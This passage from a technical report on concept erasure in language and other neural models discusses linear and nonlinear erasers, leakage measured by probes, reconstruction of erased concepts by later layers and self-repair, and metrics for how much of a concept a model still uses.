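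When the concept and the task both have two values, the guarantee largely carries over. Suppose that the concept's values are equally common and that no linear classifier predicts the concept with accuracy above 1/2 + ε. Let a linear task classifier output 1 for a proportion p₁ of the examples with the concept and p₀ of those without it. Using its output as a guess about the concept gives an accuracy of 1/2 + |p₁ - p₀|/2. Since the task classifier is itself linear, this can't exceed 1/2 + ε, and so

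|p₁ - p₀| ≤ 2ε

This holds even if the concept is very unevenly distributed within each task class. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version for log loss, but only for simplified models that output one of two fixed probabilities.

The guarantee can fail when the task has more than two classes. In the exclusive-or example, a four-class classifier with the weight vectors (1, 1), (-1, 1), (-1, -1) and (1, -1) gives its highest score to the quadrant that contains the state. The quadrant determines the concept, so a second linear classifier that receives only the predicted class can recover the concept perfectly. This is possible because choosing the largest of several linear scores is a nonlinear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any data in which flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept.

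This undermines an argument from earlier work that a language model's final layer couldn't recover a linearly erased concept because that layer is linear. GPT-2's final layer scores about 50,000 possible tokens, and a softmax then turns those scores into probabilities.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on BERT's final states for short biographies, after removing gender with RLACE. Linear classifiers then predicted gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions revealed little about gender. But when they trained a classifier specifically to reveal gender, four to eight output classes were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. Those classes did not correspond to professions, so the result shows that a softmax classifier can leak the concept but doesn't show that an ordinary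 profession classifier will.

### Erasers for nonlinear information

The most direct extension of LEACE protects against quadratic predictors, which use the coordinates and all their pairwise products. Such a predictor is linear in this longer list, so the class-mean theorem applies to it. The coordinates and their products must have the same averages in every class, so the classes must have equal means and equal covariances. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) derives the smallest edit that achieves this when the classes are Gaussian. For the classes with standard deviations 1 and 3, the best common standard deviation is 2, so the edit doubles every x in the narrow class and multiplies every x in the wide class by 2/3.

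The right factor depends on the state's class, which is known for a labelled dataset but not for new text. This version of quadratic LEACE is therefore not an eraser in the usual sense of a fixed function of the state.

Even when both classes have the same means and covariances, a more complex classifier may still detect the concept. For example, three coordinates could each be 1 or -1 independently and with equal probability, with the concept present when their product is 1. Both classes then have zero means, unit variances and zero covariances, but the product still identifies the concept.

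Kernel methods such as KCE and kSAL map each state to a longer vector of nonlinear features, then apply a linear eraser to that vector. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects against linear probes of those particular features, but a new nonlinear probe can still recover the concept by combining the edited features in other ways.

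KRaM, short for Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximizer, instead trains a neural network to mix the classes. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, measure the size of a set of states by roughly how many bits it takes to store them to a given precision. For n states of dimension d, collected as the rows of a matrix Z, and a permitted error ε, this size is

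R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ)

KRaM also computes a second quantity, R(Z|K), from the same formula. For a concept with separate categories, it sets every entry of ZZᵀ that pairs states from different classes to zero, which makes R(Z|K) the sum of the sizes of the individual classes. The network is trained to maximise

R(Z|K) - λ|R(Z) - b|

where b is the original size of the whole set and λ is the weight of the penalty for changing it. If the classes lie at right angles to each other, their separate sizes add up to the size of the whole. The sum is larger when they overlap, so the objective rewards overlap. Without the penalty, the whole set could expand and leave a curved boundary between the classes. Shrinking the set would hide the concept but would also destroy other information.

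This objective doesn't guarantee erasure against any class of readers, so KRaM's protection has to be established by testing. The objective depends only on squares and products of coordinates, so reversing the sign of every state in one class leaves it unchanged. Two classes with opposite averages can therefore score as well as two classes with the same average, even though a linear probe could easily separate the first pair.

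Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, is designed to make the state and the concept statistically independent. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared strengths of the correlations between smooth functions of the state and functions of the concept. With a sufficiently rich kernel, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent, and then no reader of any kind can do better than a constant guess.

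There is no formula for the best edit, so Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the output's dependence on the original state and, if available, on task labels.
2. It selects functions of the output that preserve useful information and have zero covariance with the concept. These become the input for the next round.

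The guarantee applies only if the true HSIC reaches zero, but training lowers an estimate of it from a finite sample. In tests on BERT's states, Akbari and colleagues trained several kinds of nonlinear probe after each round and reported the highest accuracy. Obliviator brought this close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. With the best competing method, probe accuracy remained 12 to 14 percentage points above that baseline on fine-tuned BERT and 8 to 12 points above it on frozen BERT. These experiments edited states extracted from the model and did not pass them back through its later layers.

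### Measuring nonlinear leftover information

Researchers usually measure the remaining nonlinear information by training an MLP probe on the edited states and testing it on new examples. The probe's accuracy is a lower bound on what a nonlinear probe could achieve, since a larger or better-trained one might find more. But the probe may also score high by predicting the concept from something else that the edit was meant to preserve, such as the answer to a task.

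Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use two diagnostics to help distinguish these cases. The first trains a separate linear probe within each task class, such as one for surgeons and another for nurses, and applies the probe that matches each example's true profession. Profession is constant within each class, so it can't help the probe predict gender. The second trains an MLP probe with one to three hidden layers of 128 units on all the examples together.

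Their own method, topological concept representations (TCR), summarises how well a probe can recover each concept and how much erasing one concept damages another. They use it to separate the concept from the task before applying an existing eraser. The experiments included three text datasets with BERT-base states reduced to 128 dimensions:

- **Biographies:** remove gender and predict whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse.
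- **Tweets:** remove dialect and predict whether the tweet originally mentioned another user.
- **Comments:** remove whether the comment refers to gender or sexual orientation, and predict toxicity.

Each cell below gives the within-class score followed by the MLP score. Zero means chance and 100 means perfect prediction.

| Edit | Biographies | Tweets | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 / 98.9 | 61.8 / 56.0 | 51.9 / 42.8 |
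| LEACE | 95.1 / 98.1 | 38.1 / 55.1 | 33.4 / 36.0 |
| INLP | 77.6 / 93.6 | 34.5 / 53.0 | 30.0 / 31.4 |
| KRaM | 58.7 / 76.6 | 23.6 / 36.4 | 22.9 / 11.4 |
| Obliviator | 86.4 / 93.4 | 30.8 / 50.0 | 24.3 / 21.5 |
| TCR, then LEACE | 95.8 / 98.6 | 30.4 / 56.5 | 10.2 / 37.8 |

All of these edits kept an ordinary linear probe's score below 10. But after LEACE, the MLP probe recovered gender from the biographies and dialect from the tweets almost as well as before.

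In the biographies, LEACE itself may cause part of the within-class difference, because making the means equal overall conflicts with making them equal within each task class, as He and colleagues proved. Gender and profession are strongly correlated in the training data, where one of the two professions accounts for about 90% of one gender and 13% of the other.

KRaM had the lowest MLP score on all three datasets. Its 76.6 on the biographies is hard to interpret, because predicting gender from profession alone would score about 76.5. The within-class score of 58.7 shows that KRaM left some gender information beyond what profession reveals. The tweet and comment test sets are balanced so that the task label doesn't help predict the concept, so KRaM's lower scores there are clearer evidence of stronger removal. KRaM also damaged the task more, reducing accuracy at predicting profession from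 96.8% to 68.2%, while LEACE reduced it to 76.6%.

The Obliviator results don't necessarily contradict those of Akbari and colleagues. Pont and Garth chose each method's settings for the best task performance while keeping the linear probe's score below 10. They didn't select for low nonlinear leakage, so the chosen settings may have stopped Obliviator well short of full erasure.

The two diagnostics can also move in opposite directions. In the comments, using TCR before LEACE lowered the within-class score from 33.4 to 10.2 but raised the MLP score from 36.0 to 37.8. A low score on either one therefore does not establish that the concept is gone.

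A strong probe might also learn to compute the concept from the words themselves. For word-level concepts, such as part of speech, one control is to give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same probe to predict it. The probe can succeed on new sentences only by memorising which label goes with which word. If it does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real concept, its accuracy on the concept may come from memorisation too. For sentence-level concepts, one can compare the probe's accuracy with that of the same probe trained on the states of a randomly initialised model.

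### The limits of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much other information can remain when no reader of any kind can recover the concept. Let X be the original state, A the concept and Z the edited state. Perfect erasure means that the mutual information I(Z;A) is zero. Since the eraser sees only X,

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A)

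where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the concept is known. Perfect erasure therefore has to remove at least I(X;A), the information that the state held about the concept. For a concept with two values, this is at most one bit.

For example, suppose that states x₁ and x₂ occur only without the concept, x₃ and x₄ occur only with it, and all four are equally common. An eraser can send x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another. The output then carries no information about the concept but keeps one of the original two bits, the most that the bound allows.

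The paper constructs erasers that reach the bound when the classes have the same set of probabilities, as they do here. It claims that the bound is out of reach when the probabilities differ, but this isn't true if the eraser can use randomness and extra outputs. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equally common within their class, while x₃ makes up 90% of the other class and x₄ makes up 10%. Three outputs can occur with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both classes:

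- x₁ always goes to the first output, and x₂ goes to the second or third.
- x₃ goes to the first or second output, and x₄ always goes to the third.

If the random choices have suitable probabilities, the output is independent of the concept. Anyone who knows both the output and the concept can still identify the original state, which is the condition for reaching the bound.

The theory assumes a finite set of states, each of which occurs with only one value of the concept. The two Gaussian classes break both assumptions, but perfect erasure is still possible for them because keeping only the sign of x removes the concept entirely and preserves one bit. Real embeddings also require estimating the probabilities from limited data. On word vectors and GPT-4 text embeddings, the paper's erasers leaked less information about the concept than competing methods did, but without the theory's guarantee.

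The bound also overstates how much information a transformer can use, because it counts bits regardless of whether later layers can use them. When all the states in each class are equally likely, even an arbitrary reshuffling can reach the bound, but a model with fixed weights probably couldn't use the result.

### Whether a strong probe's findings count

If a concept counts as present whenever the state has any statistical dependence on it, the strongest probe gives the best evidence. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues similarly argue that an erased concept should be inaccessible to nonlinear networks, because most modern models are nonlinear.

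The main objection to this standard is that it counts too much information as present. A layer computes its output from its input, so it can't add information about the concept that the input lacked. By this measure, the original words contain at least as much information about sentiment as any later state does, and a strong enough probe could extract it without help from the model. Akbari and colleagues add that, without some limit on complexity, a function can find a pattern in a finite sample even when the state and the concept are independent. Testing on new examples guards against these false patterns, but it doesn't show whether the model or the probe worked out the concept.

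Ravfogel and colleagues instead use V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen class of predictors, V, can use. Unlike mutual information, it can increase as a model processes its input. For example, an MLP that computes |x| lets linear predictors recover the concept when they couldn't before.

The appropriate class of probes depends on the purpose of the erasure. Someone who publishes edited embeddings can't control which probes others will train, so any information that a strong probe can find matters. For an edit inside a transformer, the information that matters is what the remaining layers can use. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units, far more than any hidden layer in Pont and Garth's probes, so it would be hard to dismiss a result from one of these probes on the grounds that the probe is much more powerful than the model's own layers. But the probe is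 trained specifically to find the concept, while the model's weights are fixed, so the probe's success shows only that a layer of that kind could extract the concept.

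## Copies at other positions and reconstruction by later layers

After a concept is erased at one layer, later layers can write it back into the residual stream, but only from information the edit left behind. In a 2026 experiment on an astronomy transformer, no linear probe could recover the erased feature at the edited layer, but a probe one attention step later recovered it almost as well as in the unedited model.

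### Routes back into the residual stream

Let δ' be the difference between the class means that remains at a token position after an edit. If the next step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix M and adds the product to the stream, the difference becomes

δ' + Mδ'

This is zero whenever δ' is zero, so a linear step that reads only the edited position can't undo linear guardedness. Later layers can restore the concept only by using a remaining mean difference, reading another position, or applying a nonlinear step.

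After the projection, features correlated with the concept often still differ in their means. Suppose the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents clothing, and the second differs by 0.8 on average between sentences about men and sentences about women. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves this difference in place. If a later layer adds the second coordinate to the first, the first coordinate again differs by 0.8 on average between the two groups. LEACE prevents this at the edited position because it removes the concept's covariance with every coordinate, including clothing.

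Attention can bring the concept in from another position, such as a comma, where Tigges and colleagues found a copy of sentiment. An attention head applies a linear function to each state it reads and outputs a weighted average of the results. Suppose the state at an unedited comma has a component of 3 along the sentiment direction in positive reviews and -3 in negative ones. A head that gives the comma a weight of 0.5 and copies this component adds 1.5 or -1.5 along that direction at a later position. Even when the edit covers every position, the head's matrices can turn a copy stored along another direction u back into a component along the removed direction v.

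If researchers fit an eraser to the average over positions, attention can still recover the concept even when the eraser runs at every position. Suppose a sequence has two tokens whose components along a direction the eraser leaves in place are 1 and -1 when the concept is present, and -1 and 1 when it is absent. The average is 0 in both cases, so a linear probe on the average can't detect the concept. An attention head that gives the two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 outputs 0.6 when the concept is present and -0.6 when it is absent.

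A few positions may be enough for this kind of repair. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) zeroed out 30% of the input to a toy transformer on 80-token sequences and found that a small subset of positions carried most of the repair signal. This is only indirect evidence about erasure, because zeroing out input damages much more than one concept.

The nonlinear route can run through an MLP, as in the earlier example where a layer computes |x| and so gives the classes different averages. It can also run through normalisation, because most transformers rescale each state to a standard size before passing it to a layer. Suppose that states with the concept are (3, 4) or (-3, 0), equally often, and states without it are (-3, 4) or (3, 0), also equally often. Both classes have the mean (0, 2). Dividing each state by its length moves the mean to (-0.2, 0.4) for states with the concept and (0.2,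 0.4) for states without it, so a linear probe can now find a concept that was linearly guarded before normalisation.

### Erasing galaxy size from an astronomy model

AION-1 is a transformer trained on more than 200 million astronomical observations. The base version has about 300 million parameters, and its encoder has 12 layers and a 768-number state, like BERT-base. The model converts a galaxy's image and brightness measurements into 585 tokens. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model predicts redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by cosmic expansion, which astronomers use to estimate distance.

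They first showed that the prediction depends on how spread out the galaxy looks. With real images, the predictions had an R² of 0.931, where R² is the share of the variance explained and always guessing the average gives zero. Replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered R² to 0.556, and the predictions worsened most for the most extended galaxies.

They then erased this size feature from the first layer's output. They measured size as the share of a galaxy's light that falls outside a telescope fibre's aperture, on a logarithmic scale. They fitted a LEACE eraser, which removes one direction, to the average token states of 54,204 galaxies, then applied it at all 585 positions and let the other 11 layers run as usual. At each later stage, they trained new linear probes on the average token state and tested them on 13,551 other galaxies. As a control, they fitted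 a second eraser to randomly shuffled size labels.

| Stage | Size: unedited / erased / control | Redshift: unedited / erased / control |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 output (edited) | 0.903 / 0.000 / 0.902 | 0.820 / 0.715 / 0.819 |
| Layer 2, after attention | 0.912 / 0.909 / 0.912 | 0.823 / 0.817 / 0.823 |
| Layer 2, after MLP | 0.915 / 0.910 / 0.914 | 0.836 / 0.817 / 0.830 |
| End of encoder | 0.936 / 0.913 / 0.932 | 0.918 / 0.865 / 0.908 |

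The probe's R² for size fell to zero at the edited layer but rose to 0.909 after one attention step, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. A poorly estimated direction can't explain this, because the erasure worked on new galaxies at the edited layer.

Attention can't have copied the information from an unedited position, because the eraser ran at every token. The next MLP had not yet run, so it can't have converted nonlinear information into linear form. Two explanations remain. Attention may have weighted the tokens unequally, and the guarantee covers only their average, not each token. Or a nonlinear step, in normalisation or in calculating the attention weights, may have converted the information into linear form. Zhang and colleagues don't establish which of these happened, or whether the model recomputed the old representation of size or formed a different one.

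Redshift behaved differently. Erasing size lowered the redshift probe's score by 0.105 at the edited layer. This gap from the unedited model shrank to 0.006 after the next attention step, then widened to 0.054 by the end of the encoder, compared with 0.011 for the control. Over those later layers, the probe's score rose by 0.095 in the unedited model but by only 0.048 in the edited one, even though a new probe could read size almost perfectly. One possible reason is that the restored size feature lies along a different direction, which a new probe can learn to read but the model's fixed weights can't fully use.

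The experiment covers one model and one feature, with a single shuffled control. It is enough to show that a probe's failure at the edited layer is weak evidence of what a probe will find one step later.

### Concept scrubbing

If one attention step can restore a concept, the eraser has to run again after it. Belrose and colleagues introduced a procedure for this in *LEACE*, which they call concept scrubbing:

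1. Run a set of labelled texts through the embedding and collect the states that enter the first layer.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to those states and apply it to them.
3. Run the layer on the erased states and collect the states that enter the next layer.
4. Fit a new eraser to these states, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

Each edit changes the states that later layers receive, so erasers fitted to the unedited model may remove the wrong directions when switched on together, although fitting them all this way would be simpler.

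For example, suppose the class means differ by (2, 0) at the first layer, and this layer adds a further difference of (0, 1) from another position. In the unedited model, the difference at the second layer is (2, 1). If the first eraser removes (2, 0), only (0, 1) remains at the second layer. A second eraser fitted to the unedited model projects out the direction of (2, 1), which leaves (-0.4, 0.8), a difference 89% as long as (0, 1). If the second eraser is instead fitted in sequence, after the first is applied, it removes all of (0, 1).

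Projecting out one fixed vector at every layer has the same weakness. In the example, removing the first coordinate at every layer leaves the (0, 1) unchanged. Projecting out a fixed vector achieves linear guardedness at every layer only if the mean difference stays parallel to that vector, and Henry's measurements suggest that mean differences usually rotate. The fixed projection has the advantage of making the component along v zero for any input, whereas scrubbing makes the class means equal only for data like the texts that the researchers used to fit it.

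Belrose and colleagues apply each eraser just after normalisation, so normalisation can't undo the erasure before the layer reads the state. In the models they tested, Pythia and LLaMA, normalisation acts on the copy that a layer reads, not on the running sum. The sum can therefore still contain the concept, which is another reason every layer needs its own eraser.

The procedure is practical because LEACE removes few dimensions, whereas INLP removes so many that applying it at several layers makes the model output gibberish. Belrose and colleagues fitted their erasers on about 4.2 million tokens per model. Storing every state between steps took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing the states avoids the storage, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers. Belrose and colleagues found that scrubbing part of speech harmed text prediction far more than removing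 random directions did.

Scrubbing can leave concept information behind. Where attention runs before the MLP, an eraser at the start of a layer doesn't remove what attention restores within that layer, and the AION-1 result suggests that attention can restore nearly all of the erased information. Each eraser also targets only what a state reveals about its own label. A word's state may no longer reveal that word's part of speech but still reveal its neighbour's, which attention can then pass to the neighbour. The next eraser removes this information if it arrives in linear form, but nonlinear information passes through every eraser in the sequence.

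### Directions that the model clears itself

The component along a direction can be close to zero even if nobody has edited the model. The deletion that Dao and colleagues found in a four-layer model, GELU-4L, is an example: later heads cancel the output b of a first-layer head. Their measure of how much of b remains in a later state a is the projection ratio

a·b / ‖b‖²

which is 1 if all of b is present and 0 if none is. The median ratio fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. When they hid b from the values that the deleting heads read, it stayed at 0.91. It then declined in the layers that followed, so other components probably take part in the deletion as well.

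An MLP or head in the second layer could have read b and written a related result along another direction before the deletion. A researcher who measured the projection only after the third layer would find it close to zero and might wrongly conclude that the model had never used the information. Measuring the projection at every layer avoids this mistake.

Deletion can also interfere with an edit. Suppose a researcher projects out b at one position, but the deleting heads read b from another position that the edit missed. The heads still write the negative of b to the edited position, leaving a component of about -0.9 times b that a linear probe can still read. Dao and colleagues didn't test this case, but it follows from how the heads work.

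Direct logit attribution can mislead when applied to only one part of such a pair. It multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix to estimate how much that component makes each possible next token more or less likely. In a sentence about the top or bottom of a cupboard, the first-layer head appeared to make "bottom" more likely. Replacing the head's input with unrelated text did not change this apparent effect. Across 30 text samples, the deleting heads cancelled an average of about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution.

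The example is also limited because, if the head writes nearly the same vector whatever the text, the later heads are deleting something closer to a constant than to a concept. Dao and colleagues studied only this one head in detail, so it's unclear how often models erase what is written in directions that hold concepts.

### Compensation by other components

Removing a concept can change a model's output less than expected even if no layer restores the concept. Suppose that a concept adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and that a later component reads the concept and subtracts 3. Removing the concept removes both contributions, so the score falls by 7 points instead of 10. The later component has only stopped subtracting, but it looks as though it repaired 3 points of damage.

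Researchers call this general pattern self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, trace it to a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that normally supply the name, backup heads contributed more. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of the much larger Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later attributed self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. They thought it unlikely that a single mechanism explains self-repair.

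Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is one, and that it works like the subtraction in the example above. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false versions of the same statements. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the true-or-false verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0, halfway between the values for the true and false versions, to -1, the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much each later component supported the verdict:

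E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the component's support that doesn't depend on the signal. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal, so its support for the verdict grows as the signal weakens. If a component switched on only after the damage, its support would instead stay flat and then rise.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three intervention strengths predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of the response's range. In GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten of the heads in the name-choosing circuit. Seven of those heads followed the law, all with negative slopes.

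This is good evidence that some apparent repair is already happening before anyone edits the model. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights link them to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion with negative slopes may not be typical. The four large models also performed only one task.

The same scale shows a risk in plain projection. Suppose the component along v is 6 for the true version and 4 for the false one. The neutral value is then 5, but projection sets the component to 0. That corresponds to λ = -5 for the true version, far past the value for the opposite class, and to λ = 5 for the false version. The linear law holds only between -1 and 1, so it can't be used to predict how later parts of the model will respond to such extreme values. LEACE makes this problem much smaller by keeping the overall mean.

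Other recent results are harder to explain with a single mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. The net response of the backup heads grew, while heads that normally suppress copying lost almost all their effect. The loss of suppression fits the account by Ahmad and colleagues. But when the experimenters blocked the retrieval heads' output only to selected backup heads, those backup heads didn't increase their contribution. Their response to the full removal must therefore depend on changes elsewhere in the model.

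Sometimes a model compensates for a removed component without any other component responding, because several components already hold the same information. In AION-1's first layer, one attention head encoded galaxy size better than any other, with an R² of 0.767. A probe on the other 11 heads still reached 0.771, and switching off the best head barely changed the redshift predictions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for hidden backups by first removing the main components and then testing which others have become important. The same approach could help after a concept edit, since removing one copy may reveal which other copy the model uses instead.

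### When the effects of several edits add up

Researchers who remove a concept at several places would like to test each edit separately and add up the effects. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out when this is valid. The theory writes a layer's result as

F(x) = F₀(x) + α₁(x)v₁ + α₂(x)v₂ + ...

where each term is what one component adds along a fixed direction. If the model's answer depends on a linear score of F, and deleting one term leaves the others unchanged, then deleting several terms changes the score by the sum of their separate effects.

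Projecting out a term's direction removes that term and any component that other terms have along the same direction. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with coefficients 2 and 5, so that the sum is (5, 4). Deleting the first term leaves (3, 4), whereas projecting out v₁ leaves (0, 4). Two projections can therefore overlap in what they remove, and their effects don't add unless the directions are at right angles.

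Even with pure deletion, the other terms may change. Within a layer, the MLP reads a state r that includes the output of attention. If an edit deletes η from that output, the MLP's own contribution changes by

g(r - η) - g(r)

where g is normalisation followed by the MLP. The additive prediction leaves out this interaction. Suppose that g(r) = r², r = 3 and η = 1. The edit removes 1 directly, but the MLP's output also falls from 9 to 4, so the total drops by 6. For small edits, the interaction is roughly proportional to η, and Khemais proves that the error of this approximation shrinks with the square of η if g's curvature is bounded. The interaction is exactly zero if the edit touches only the MLP and no later layer reads the result.

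Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up values by key. A marker showed whether the query was the key itself or a coded substitute that the model had to decode first. In one network, deleting part of a single head's output made the model decode plain queries as well as coded ones. It gave the wrongly decoded answer to 93% of plain queries but still answered 96.3% of coded ones correctly. When the edit was extended to the MLP in the same layer, the model instead treated 97.7% of coded queries as plain and answered 99.7% of plain ones correctly.

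The larger edit thus reversed the effect of the smaller one. Interaction may have contributed, but even the additive estimate implies a reversal. The average score of a matched pair of queries started at only about 4.2, and the larger edit removed about 6.3 points from it.

Across 39 combinations of edits, the additive prediction matched the edited network less often as the interaction grew, with a rank correlation of -0.83. In the first 14 combinations, a clear threshold had seemed to separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Nine of the 39 did not fit this threshold, and Khemais withdrew the claim.

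The theory covers one layer whose output goes straight to the final score, and it sets no limit on interactions between layers, which can be substantial. In models with two main neurons for the true-or-false verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that slightly weakening both neurons together changed later components by more than the sum of the effects of weakening each one alone. The effect of an eraser at every layer therefore has to be measured with all the erasers running.

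## How much of the concept survives on tasks that need it

A probe tests whether information about a concept remains in a model's state. To find out whether the model still uses that information, one has to test the edited model on a task it can't do well without the concept. The two tests often give different results. In BERT's last layer, for example, a linear probe can detect where phrases begin, but removing that information doesn't make the model worse at predicting words.

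### Finding a concept and using it

Four combinations are possible, and each has a known case:

- **Found and used:** coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) in BERT-base. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe that identified it from the last layer's states with 92.3% accuracy. Removing it lowered word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing as many random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.
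- **Found but not used:** the starts of phrases, in the same layer. The probe's accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the commoner answer. After the removal, word prediction was 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before.
- **Used but not found:** gender in the 48-layer GPT-2 after the RLACE edit. A linear probe at the edited layer was at chance, but the model kept 84% of its preference for the matching pronoun.
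- **Neither:** citrus fruits, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 copies out a sentence about a painting. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, such concepts almost never appeared in a readout of the model's states unless the prompt brought them up. Copying the sentence doesn't require them either.

Someone who removes a concept wants the last combination, which takes both tests to establish. Elazar and colleagues argue that a model can't use information that a probe can't find, so they test for use only where a probe succeeds. The GPT-2 result shows that this assumption is unreliable when the probe is linear.

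A claim that a model does not use a concept should also specify the layer. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word that BERT had to predict and removed phrase-boundary information from earlier layers, the removal hurt prediction most at layers 5 and 7 for the starts of phrases and at layer 6 for the ends. BERT may therefore stop using phrase boundaries before the last layer, even though that layer still encodes them.

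Across their six linguistic properties, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removal was about 0.09. Six points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but later work on other models also finds that probe accuracy is a poor guide to where a concept matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, a probe on the full state could tell two tasks apart at every layer, largely because the tasks used different words. Intervening, however, had its largest effect at layer 5.

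A probe's weights may also point to the wrong features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Removing features chosen partly for their activity changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for removing the features best aligned with the probe.

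### The retained share and its floor

A score after removal means little until one knows what a solver without the concept could score. The retained share corrects for this:

retained share = (score after removal - floor) / (score before removal - floor)

The floor is the best score a solver without the concept could reach. This report introduces this measure, which doesn't come from the papers below.

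Suppose that a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet is/are". The concept is whether the subject is singular or plural. Before the edit the model is right 96% of the time, and afterwards 78%. If the floor is taken to be 50%, the score for tossing a coin, the retained share is

(78 - 50) / (96 - 50) = 28/46 ≈ 61%

But if 70% of the test sentences need the plural, always answering "are" scores 70% without any knowledge of the subject. The retained share is then

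(78 - 70) / (96 - 70) = 8/26 ≈ 31%

The second figure is the right one for this test set, but it may still be too high. If the noun nearest the verb has the same number as the subject in 78% of the sentences, a model that copies the nearest noun's number also scores 78%. Relative to that baseline, the edited model has retained no information about the subject.

Balancing the two answers removes the first problem. One way to look for other problems is to give the unedited model sentences rewritten to hide the subject's number, for example with "the sheep" as the subject, and score its answers against the original verbs. Another solver might score higher on these sentences, so this method can underestimate the floor but can't overestimate it, except through sampling error. Underestimating the floor makes the retained share too high.

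Noise also affects the retained share more when the floor is close to the original score. With 1,000 test sentences, an accuracy of 78% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Dividing by the 26 points between the floor (70%) and the original score (96%) gives a standard error of about 5 points in the retained share. If the original score were 75%, the gap would be 5 points, and the same calculation would give 26 points.

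The share of accuracy a model keeps can overstate the share of information it keeps. If both answers are equally common and errors are equally common in both directions, answers with 96% accuracy provide 0.76 bits about the subject's number, and answers with 78% accuracy provide 0.24 bits. The model whose accuracy falls from 96% to 78% therefore keeps 61% of its accuracy above the 50% floor but only 32% of the bits in its answers.

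Published work mostly reports the raw change:

- Elazar and colleagues use word-prediction accuracy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the edit shifts the model's probabilities over all possible words.
- Belrose and colleagues use the loss on text prediction, in bits per byte.
- *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), which applies erasure to models of brain recordings, uses the drop in task score and calls it the erasure contribution.

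Another common choice is to calculate the retained share by dividing the edited model's score by the original score. This treats a score of zero as retaining nothing, which is right for some measures but overstates retention on multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options scores 25%.

A floor of zero suits the two gender measures that Limisiewicz and colleagues used, because a model without stereotypes should score zero on both. After their edit to LLaMA 7B, the retained share is -2% on the choice between "he" and "she" but 78% on WinoBias. The retained share therefore depends on the task as well as the edit.

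### Controls

A drop in score could come from losing the concept or from general damage. Three checks help to separate them.

The first control is to remove random directions, as in the probing experiments, but measure the task score. It should remove as many directions as the eraser actually does. Even then, removing a concept direction often disturbs the states more, whatever the direction represents, because it carries much more of their variation than a random one does. A stricter control also matches how far the edit moves the states.

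The EEG paper adds two variants that fit the eraser to shuffled labels or to random noise. It also trains a new linear probe on the edited states to check whether the eraser worked. If the eraser failed, a small drop in score wouldn't be evidence that the model ignores the concept.

The second check is a task that doesn't need the concept. In the verb example, past-tense sentences would work, since "walked" goes with both "the key" and "the keys". If the edited model also gets much worse at predicting these verbs, part of its decline on "is" and "are" probably comes from damage to more than the concept.

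The third is to record log-probabilities alongside accuracy, because accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. Suppose the model gives "are" 95% of the probability shared between the two verb forms before the edit and 60% afterwards. Its answer is correct both times, but the log-odds in favour of "are" (the difference between the two log-probabilities) fall from 2.94 to 0.41, or 14% of the original value. The total probability of the two forms is also worth recording. If it falls from 30% to 0.1% while their ratio stays the same, the model's output still reflects the subject's number, but the model no longer predicts a verb.

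### Amnesic probing on BERT

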